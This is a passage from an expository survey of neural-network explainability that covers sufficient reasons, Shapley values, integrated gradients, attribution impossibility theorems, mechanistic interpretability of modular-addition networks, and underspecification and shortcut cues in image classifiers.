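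De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier found a change that flips the decision from those it could not decide. This took 74 minutes per image and gave 207 pixels with such a change and 249 undecided ones. The guarantee is also weaker than the definition of a sufficient reason requires, because it covers changes of at most a quarter of the brightness range in each of the other pixels, while the definition lets them take any value. In November 2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* still reported that verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks.

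### Reasons that usually hold

A sufficient reason must guarantee the same class for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no real scan would have. Probabilistic versions require only that the class stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the other inputs vary at random. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) expresses strict sufficiency as a probability of 1, so the looser versions lower this number. If all combinations are equally likely, sharpness alone gives a flag with probability 3/4, so {x₁} is enough at a threshold of 0.7.

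This shortens explanations but makes them harder to compute. Computing the probability requires counting inputs, which is #P-complete even for a single neuron. Fixing more inputs can also lower the probability. For the scan (1, 1, 0), fixing sharpness alone gives 3/4, but fixing both sharpness and the absence of a swelling gives only 1/2. A solver that tries to free sharpness, the shadow and the swelling in that order ends with {x₁, x₂}, although x₁ alone would be enough. The answer also depends on which distribution the other inputs come from.

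### Rewriting a network as a logical circuit

Logic can also describe a whole classifier. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2019) rewrite any fully connected two-class ReLU network exactly as a combination of linear classifiers joined by AND and OR. Each ReLU computes max(0, z), the larger of two linear formulas, 0 and z, so a neuron contributes a maximum over two cases if its output weight is positive and a minimum if it is negative. A maximum becomes an OR because it is at least zero when any case is, while a minimum becomes an AND because it requires every case to be at least zero.

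For the one-input network with logit 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1) − 1, the class is 1 exactly when

(−1 ≥ 0 AND 3 − 4x ≥ 0) OR (2x − 1 ≥ 0 AND 3 − 2x ≥ 0).

The first bracket is never true, so the rule is that x lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This is easier to read than the separate formulas for the network's three linear regions, none of which contains the whole rule.

In general, the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that a circuit needs only the on-off patterns that occur on the decision boundary, and there can be far fewer of these. They reduced a network with about 700,000 parameters, trained on points in the plane, to six linear classifiers joined by OR.

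Snyder and Vishwanath also trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, and found that parts of the circuits nearly always picked out individual digits. In one network that had overfitted, a part that excluded fours had memorised the training examples. Replacing it with a newly trained network cut the share of test fours on the wrong side from 45 to 9 per cent and raised test accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. The main obstacle is finding the patterns on the boundary. A grid search is enough in the plane, but they know of no efficient method for inputs with many dimensions.

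### Shapley values

The axiomatic programme borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the value that a set S of inputs achieves without the others. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. If the inputs join one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in v when i joins.

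The formula follows from four axioms. The scores add up to the value of all the inputs minus the value of none. Two inputs get the same score if adding either one to any set that contains neither changes the set's value by the same amount. An input gets zero if adding it never changes a set's value. If v is the sum of two other value functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores under those two. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) uses the classical theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms.

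In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to machine learning. In a standard version, v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others vary. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) found that the formula Lundberg and Lee printed violates their rule that the scores must account for the output. In one counterexample the scores add up to 1 although the output is 2. The Shapley formula above does not have this problem.

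For the scan (1, 1, 1), with all combinations equally likely, the average output is 3/8 when no input is fixed. It is 3/4 with sharpness fixed, 1/2 with only the shadow, only the swelling or both fixed, and 1 with sharpness and either sign fixed. Sharpness therefore adds 3/8 if it joins first and 1/2 if it joins second or last, so

φ₁ = (3/8 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 11/24, or about 0.46.

The shadow and the swelling get 0.08 each. The three scores add up to 5/8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 3/8.

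The number of sets doubles with every input, and computing exact values for networks is #P-hard. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to bound v over many sets at once. This gave exact values for a network with 25 inputs in about five minutes. An MNIST image divided into 64 blocks took 34 seconds, because v was constant over large groups of sets. For larger problems, practitioners estimate the values from a sample of sets.

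### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image, and adds up the gradient along the straight line between them:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and an input that never affects the function's output gets a score of zero. Adding two functions adds their scores, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

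The gradient requires a smooth function, such as x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃), which agrees with the three-input classifier on all eight combinations of inputs. For the scan (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0), the integrated-gradients score is ∫(2α − α²)dα = 2/3 for sharpness and 1/6 for each of the other two inputs. If we replace x₁ with x₁², the formula still agrees with the classifier on all eight combinations, but the scores become 5/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The scores therefore depend on intermediate values that no real input takes.

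The baseline matters even more. Shapley values can also use a single baseline, whose values replace those of the inputs outside S. The table gives the Shapley values for the scan (1, 1, 1) under four comparisons.

| Compared with | Sharpness | Shadow | Swelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs, equally likely | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A blurred scan with neither sign, (0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
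| A sharp scan with neither sign, (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A blurred scan with both signs, (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is correct for a different question, and the baseline serves as the philosophers' foil, the case with which the decision is compared. A patient who asks why the network flagged this scan probably wants it compared with a sharp, healthy one. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network relies on a dark patch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that every attribution method depends on such assumptions, and that scores published without stating them are underdetermined.

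### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

For the sharp scan with neither sign, (1, 0, 0), the Shapley values over all eight inputs are 5/24 for sharpness and −7/24 for each sign. Sharpness gets a sizeable score although it is irrelevant in the logical sense. If the classifier instead flags sharp scans with at least one of three signs, the values for a sharp scan with none of them are 17/64 for sharpness and −15/64 for each sign. Sharpness is still the only irrelevant feature, but it now has the largest score in absolute value.

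Marques-Silva and Huang found the same problem in a decision tree with four inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur in Boolean functions with any number of inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that the reverse error can also occur, with relevant inputs scoring zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which even a crucial input scores zero.

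Defenders can answer that the axioms still hold. Before anyone knows whether the scan shows a sign of disease, learning that it is sharp raises the chance of a flag from 7/16 to 7/8, and the score reflects this. The axioms require a zero score only for an input that makes no difference to any set, and sharpness makes a difference to some. But defenders who give this answer concede that the scores do not show which inputs the decision depended on.

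Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the choice of v rather than to Shapley's formula, and propose value functions based on whether the class stays the same. For example, v(S) can be 1 if S guarantees the class and 0 otherwise. For the scan (1, 0, 0), sharpness then gets 0 and each sign gets 1/2, in line with the sufficient reason. However, computing v now requires checking sufficiency, which is coNP-complete for networks. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also defends a redefined score, but advises against using existing implementations of SHAP where rigour is essential.

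### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a score alone, such as whether the output rises or falls when input j moves within a distance δ of its actual value. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline distribution. If the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, a linear method scores each input as if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

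The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Input j can take every value in an interval that extends beyond the δ-neighbourhood on both sides, and the baseline has a positive probability of falling in the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood.
2. The set of possible models is rich. For each behaviour the user wants to tell apart, it contains every model that behaves that way inside the neighbourhood and is continuous with two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can meet this condition.

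Under these assumptions, any test based only on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a test correctly identifies at least 80 per cent of falling models in the worst case, it correctly identifies at most 20 per cent of rising ones in the worst case, which is no better than a biased coin would do.

A model with one input shows why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Suppose one function rises near 1 and another falls there, but both equal 1 at the input and at the baseline. Completeness requires each score to equal the difference between those two values, so both scores are 0. The score depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, which gives no information about how the model behaves near the input.

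The theorem rules out any general guarantee that increasing an input with a positive score raises the output, or that the model ignores an input with a zero score. It does not show that the scores mislead for every trained network, since training may produce only well-behaved models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time for a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, and their experiments suggest that the scores can mislead for trained networks too.

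The theorem does not apply to some other methods. The plain gradient, for example, is not complete, and it reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in the input. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. A user can also run the model many times with changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases in which a model depends on a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms.

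*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) summarises the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because Shapley values have both. Its own result is that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, complete and stable across models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and shows that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid this failure.

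### The network's mechanism and history

Sufficient reasons, Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so removing the idle third neuron from the hand-built network for the two Gaussian clouds does not change its explanations. Even the circuit of Snyder and Vishwanath need not resemble the network's architecture. So none of these methods can show which layer combined the shadow with the sharpness of the image, or whether the network represents a shadow at all.

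They also take the trained weights as given. For the classifier that labelled animals in snow as wolves, the snowy pixels might form a sufficient reason. This would expose the shortcut, but not how the network learned it from the training photographs. Similarly, a patient could learn which pixels guarantee the flag, but not what the network computed from them.

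## The view that the explanation is the algorithm inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the steps that sufficient reasons and attribution scores leave out. Supporters of this approach hold that the weights of a trained network encode an algorithm, and that researchers can recover and describe it in terms people understand. The algorithm works on features, such as the presence of a shadow in a scan. A circuit is the subset of neurons and connections that carries out a particular step or task.

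*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) names two assumptions behind this search: that an algorithm simpler than the whole network can explain its behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries the algorithm out. In practice, researchers rely on four working assumptions:

- Linear directions: each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's representation, so a weighted sum is enough to read its strength.
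- Locality: different components do different jobs, so an experimenter can change one without disturbing the rest.
- Sparsity: only a few features or components matter for any one task.
- Composition: later features combine earlier ones, so someone who understands the parts and their connections understands the whole.

### When a simpler model counts as a description

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a short algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

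The short algorithm H has a few named variables. A researcher assigns each variable its own group of neurons in the network N and chooses a rule τ that translates the state of those neurons into values of the variables. H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every permitted change i to the neurons,

τ(N after change i) = H after the matching change ω(i).

So changing the network and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change in the algorithm.

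The usual change is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher runs the network on one input but gives some neurons the values they take on another. The scan classifier flags a sharp image with a shadow or a swelling. Suppose someone claims that one of its hidden neurons records "shadow or swelling". The network flags neither a sharp scan with neither sign nor a blurred scan with a shadow. If the claim is right, copying the neuron's value from the blurred scan into the run on the sharp one should produce a flag. If the neuron instead records "sharp and shadow", its value on the blurred scan is zero and the copy should change nothing. Both accounts predict the same output on all eight ordinary inputs, so only the intervention can tell them apart.

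*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures faithfulness as the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If a feature is spread over many neurons, researchers rotate the coordinates so that the feature has its own axes, swap the values on those axes, and rotate back. Even if an algorithm scores highly, a different one could match the network equally well.

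### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add two whole numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They describe it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network has to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so for 100 and 18, which sum to 118, the answer is 5. There are 113 possible answers, and the network treats each as a class. It has one attention layer, which combines information about a and b, followed by 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

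Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, as on a clock with 113 hours:

1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
2. The attention layer and the ReLU neurons combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the corresponding formula for the sine.
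3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The logit of c is the sum of these cosines over the frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that means k(a + b − c) must be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is between 1 and 112, a + b − c must be a multiple of 113, so c is the right answer.

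A single frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the next-best one. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the scores are as follows.

| Answer c | Score at k = 14 alone | Score at all five |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| Off by 1 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
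| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

The waves all peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the right answer's smallest lead over a wrong answer rises from 0.0015 to 2.41.

The algorithm also explains why the network picks one class over another. For 100 + 18, the answers 5 and 13 are almost tied at k = 14. The right answer, 5, leads 13 by 3.60 in total, and 3.41 of this comes from k = 35 and k = 52.

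### Testing the account

The evidence from the trained weights and activations fits all four working assumptions.

| Assumption | What Nanda and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| Linear directions | Ten directions in the ReLU layer carry the cosine and sine of w(a + b) for the five frequencies, each with over 90% of its variation explained |
| Locality | In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation |
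| Sparsity | Five of the 56 possible frequencies explain 95% of the variation in the logits |
| Composition | The output weights of the neurons for k = 14 contain almost nothing but the cosine and sine for k = 14 |

Good approximations could still miss what the network relies on, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the layer's activity. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, so the rest of the layer's activity was apparently slight noise. Removing the ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

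This left step 2 partly unexplained, because a ReLU neuron cannot multiply two numbers directly. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, opened up this layer in a variant of the network that always pays equal attention to a and b. They start from the identity

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron has its own φ and supplies one thin rectangle of the area under this curve. The identity requires the phase of a neuron's output weights to be twice that of its input weights, and the trained weights fit this closely. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the layer as a whole therefore approximates the cosine that the network needs. Yip and colleagues used this to limit the layer's error in a time proportional to its number of parameters, without running it on every pair.

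### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks trained on tasks like this one can fit their training examples quickly but start to generalise only much later, which they called grokking. Nanda and colleagues' network soon labelled every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100 per cent.

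Knowing the circuit let Nanda and colleagues track what happened in between. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits, and the training loss with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, removing them raised the training loss more and more, although the test loss stayed flat. The circuit was growing, but the memorised solution still interfered with it on new pairs. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

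The sudden jump was therefore the end of a gradual process. Weight decay drives this process because the circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok, and with enough training data they generalised without delay. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly different sequence in a network with one hidden layer, trained to add modulo 23. Its memorised solution was already a distorted version of the Fourier solution. Its weights were still growing when the test loss began to fall, whereas the transformer's had been shrinking since the circuit began to form. In both networks, weight decay removed the remaining memorisation.

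### Why training arrives at cosines

Reverse engineering shows which solution a network learned, but not why it learned that one when other weights would also fit every pair. Theorists have since derived the cosines from the margin and from the training dynamics, without first inspecting a trained network.

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add modulo a prime p, with one hidden layer and x² as the activation function. They looked for the weights of a given total size that maximise the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. They proved that if the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every neuron in such a solution uses a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

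The reason for single frequencies is short. Let û(j), v̂(j) and q̂(j) be the strengths at frequency j of a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answer. The average lead that the neuron gives the right answer is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) q̂(−j),

while the sum of the squared strengths is limited. If one frequency gets the whole budget, call the result 1. If two frequencies get half each, every strength shrinks by a factor of √½, so each product is 0.35 and the total is only 0.71. Spreading the weights over several frequencies wastes them.

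By a known theorem, the weights with the lowest penalised loss approach the maximum margin as the penalty on large weights becomes very small. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights. Morwani and colleagues also needed an unusual penalty based on cubes and a training set containing every pair. With that penalty, trained networks approached the predicted margin and their neurons were almost purely single-frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, the main frequency typically accounted for about 90 per cent of a neuron's power.

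He et al. analysed the training process. A neuron with small random weights starts as a mixture of all frequencies. Early in training, each frequency grows independently, and larger ones grow faster, much like the modes of a deep linear network. The frequency that starts strongest, with input and output phases closest to the right relation, therefore outgrows the others. The random starting weights determine which frequency a neuron ends up with.

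Their analysis also predicts which wrong answers the network scores highest. When an idealised network with x² neurons and evenly spread phases adds a and b modulo p, its logits are proportional to −1 for most answers, p/2 − 1 for the right one, and p/4 − 1 for 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the answer 8 scores 10.5 on this scale, while 6 and 10 score 4.75. In ReLU networks, He and colleagues found that only the even part of the activation function (the part that is the same for x and −x) matters. Replacing ReLU with |x| or x² after training left accuracy at 100 per cent, whereas replacing it with x or x³ cut accuracy to about 4 per cent, the level of random guessing.

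*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the order of events in a similar network, in which the frequencies appear one at a time.

The margin theorem only partly matches the transformer, because it requires all 56 frequencies when p is 113 and the transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that simple networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, that one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that different training settings lead to different circuits. Theory has so far predicted the kind of feature that appears, but not how many such features a transformer will use.

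### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues use compact proofs to measure how good such an explanation is. They write a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only weaken it. The steps of the program's run serve as the proof. A good explanation should give a bound nearly as high as the one found by trying every input, with far less computation. The guarantee covers one particular set of weights on every possible input, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds on performance are calculated from a sample.

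Their largest-of-four task allows 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, input sequences. Gross and colleagues used the way attention averages its inputs to prove that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is right on all sequences that mix them. That leaves on the order of 64³ cases to check. They also found that raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The proof can therefore treat all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case, which leaves on the order of 64² cases. This second reduction lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent.

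They wrote 102 proof strategies, and understanding the network improved the guarantee even when the amount of work hardly changed. Suppose a proof needs the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two of the three numbers at a time. Minimising the two terms separately lets y take different values in each, which cannot happen in the network. Someone who knows that g depends mainly on y can avoid most of this error by moving g's average over z into the first term. Omitting that step reduced the 70.2 per cent guarantee to 34.9 per cent.

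The main obstacle is that small errors build up. Errors with random signs mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to assume that they all add up. In these transformers, one simple pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times stronger than the next, but those weights are a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about the leftovers, the error limit came out orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up, and suggest estimating the typical case as an alternative to worst-case proofs. A weak guarantee may therefore be due to a problem with either the explanation or the proof built on it.

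The method has nevertheless exposed gaps in published explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. They could get no useful guarantee from either of the two algorithms that earlier teams had proposed for this task. They then found structure in the weights that both teams had overlooked. By including it, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and the verification took a third of the time needed to check every pair of permutations.

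### Guarantees for larger networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, whatever method produced it. For larger networks, researchers have so far proved more limited results. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee supports the choice of circuit, but researchers still have to work out what the circuit computes. A search may also return a different circuit when researchers use other examples of the same behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to those examples.

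Large language models are too complex for researchers to trace circuits in them directly, so researchers usually train a simpler network to imitate certain layers and read the features from this replacement. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable those features are when one word in a sentence is swapped for a synonym. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after the swap, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. For one type of replacement for the language model GPT-2, this overlap was only 0.27 in the worst layer. The original model also contributes to this instability, since its own prediction of the next word changed in 21 per cent of such cases.

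Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a replacement's output can differ from the original's, one layer at a time. In GPT-2, both the proved limits and the largest errors they could find were larger in the later layers. Training the replacement in a new way cut the limit by about 90 per cent in one layer, but they could prove stability under rewording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

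### The objection from known mathematics

Park argues that researchers could decode the modular-addition network only because they recognised Fourier analysis, and adds that the network was a toy model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their work took much manual effort and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this one task.

Modular multiplication provides evidence for both sides. Researchers had used the Fourier transform that works for addition to analyse networks trained on multiplication. The weights seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 and gets 3⁵ = 5. When the analysis used frequencies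 of the exponents instead, the weights used only a few, as they do for addition. Researchers had missed a simple algorithm because they used the wrong mathematics, as Park's argument would suggest, but the algorithm was there and later work found it.

Defenders can also argue that a task with known mathematics is the right place to test a method, because researchers can spot its mistakes. Knowing the mathematics was not enough to reveal how the networks worked. Two teams missed structure in the permutation networks, and the numerical integration in the ReLU layer went unnoticed for almost two years. The algorithm also appears beyond small classifiers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that generates images, and other researchers have reported Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic.

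Park's objection would be much weaker if a theory could predict what to look for before anyone examined the network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier theory did not fully do this, because some of it described the weights in terms of frequencies from the start and so assumed that frequencies mattered. The paper's own analysis derives the frequencies from statistics of the training data and extends to other simple tasks such as XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Doing the same for a network that reads medical scans would require the theory of data that the field still lacks.

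## Whether equally accurate networks decide for the same reasons

Networks trained on modular addition tend to learn cosines, but their random starting weights determine which frequencies they use. Researchers disagree about whether image classifiers also vary only in such details. If networks with equal test accuracy decide in the same way, a general theory of learning could explain much of how they decide. Simon and colleagues reason that behaviour shared by many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and so should be simpler to describe than any one of them. If the networks decide differently, each needs its own explanation.

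Two networks can be similar in the labels they assign, the cues they rely on or their hidden representations, and similarity in one does not guarantee similarity in another. For instance, networks with the same decision boundary can stretch the space around their inputs very differently.

### Disagreement about individual images

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Test accuracy averaged about 94.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Most of this small spread was due to chance, since the quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

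The training runs often disagreed about particular images. One image got the right label in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If these outcomes were independent, about 21.97 per cent of runs would label both correctly, and 21.83 per cent did. Only five pairs of images in the test set differed from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

This independence is also evidence about why the networks decide as they do. If some runs relied on one cue and some on another, each run would tend to get images that share a cue right or wrong together. Jordan found almost no such grouping, so on ordinary test images, changing the seed seems to change individual close calls rather than the network's strategy. The result does not hold for images from a different source than the training data, on which runs differ in their true accuracy.

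When equally accurate networks disagree about a medical image, the patient's diagnosis can depend on which network is used. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical data set and architecture, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 networks differed detectably in accuracy from the best in their group. The 50 networks failed to agree on 1.2 per cent of blood-cell images with one architecture, and on 50 per cent of breast ultrasounds with another. The evidence that the networks were equally accurate is weaker for the ultrasounds, because there were too few images to separate networks whose measured accuracies differed by as much as 16 percentage points.

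Lockfisch and colleagues also cite a rule that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as one of them errs. With two classes, the rule holds if, among images that a share q of networks assign to class 1, a share q of those images belong to class 1. Two networks then disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that the image belongs to class 0 and a single network assigns it to class 1 is q(1 − q), and the opposite mistake is equally likely, so the network's error rate is also 2q(1 − q). More accurate networks should therefore disagree less. On retinal scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed.

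### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases in which a bad rule improves accuracy on the training data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, using the ink improves accuracy, so accurate networks will all use it and fail in the same way without it. In an underspecified problem, the good and bad rules fit the data equally well, so retraining can change how the network fails.

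They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested both groups on corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
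|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If each copy's errors were independent from one image to the next, accuracy on the 50,000 pixelated images would vary between copies with a standard deviation below 0.2 points. The measured standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the copies differ in something that affects many pixelated images at once. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would be most accurate on pixelated ones.

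Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images. Most of this increase probably reflects lower accuracy, because the error rate also rose, from 24 to 74 per cent, and in both cases the copies disagreed about two-thirds as often as they erred. D'Amour and colleagues found better evidence of divergence by testing whether the copies' accuracies varied more than they would if errors fell at random. The variation exceeded this level on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ordinary images (p = 0.203), which fits Jordan's results.

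Scale reduces some of the differences between copies of a network but does not remove them all. BiT copies disagreed on only 6 per cent of ordinary images and 25 per cent of ObjectNet images, but their accuracy varied more than that of ResNet-50 copies when the contrast changed.

D'Amour and colleagues also compared ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in how well they performed on different skin types, but the differences clearly exceeded sampling noise for only one type. The team calls the skin-type analysis exploratory.

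### Classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) lists texture, background, accompanying objects and traces of how an image was made among the cues that image classifiers are known to exploit. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate classifiers of the same photographs, a deep network and an older type of classifier that used Fisher vectors. An attribution method suggested that the deep network recognised horses by the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Editing the images confirmed this. Removing the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the deep network's, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari made the older classifier label it "horse".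 The deep network also used an irrelevant cue, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Following earlier published systems, they took 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Part of the reason was that the markers showing the left or right side of the body differed in style between the two sources. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

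DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks also used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections. Good results at a new hospital therefore would not have shown what the networks based their decisions on.

These cases show that accuracy does not determine the reasons for a decision, but they are weaker evidence that equally accurate deep networks decide for different reasons. The Fisher-vector classifier was not a deep network, and the source of each X-ray revealed its label perfectly, so retraining would probably produce the same shortcut. The copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained are better evidence, although accuracy on pixelated images does not show which cue each copy uses.

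### Evidence that representations converge

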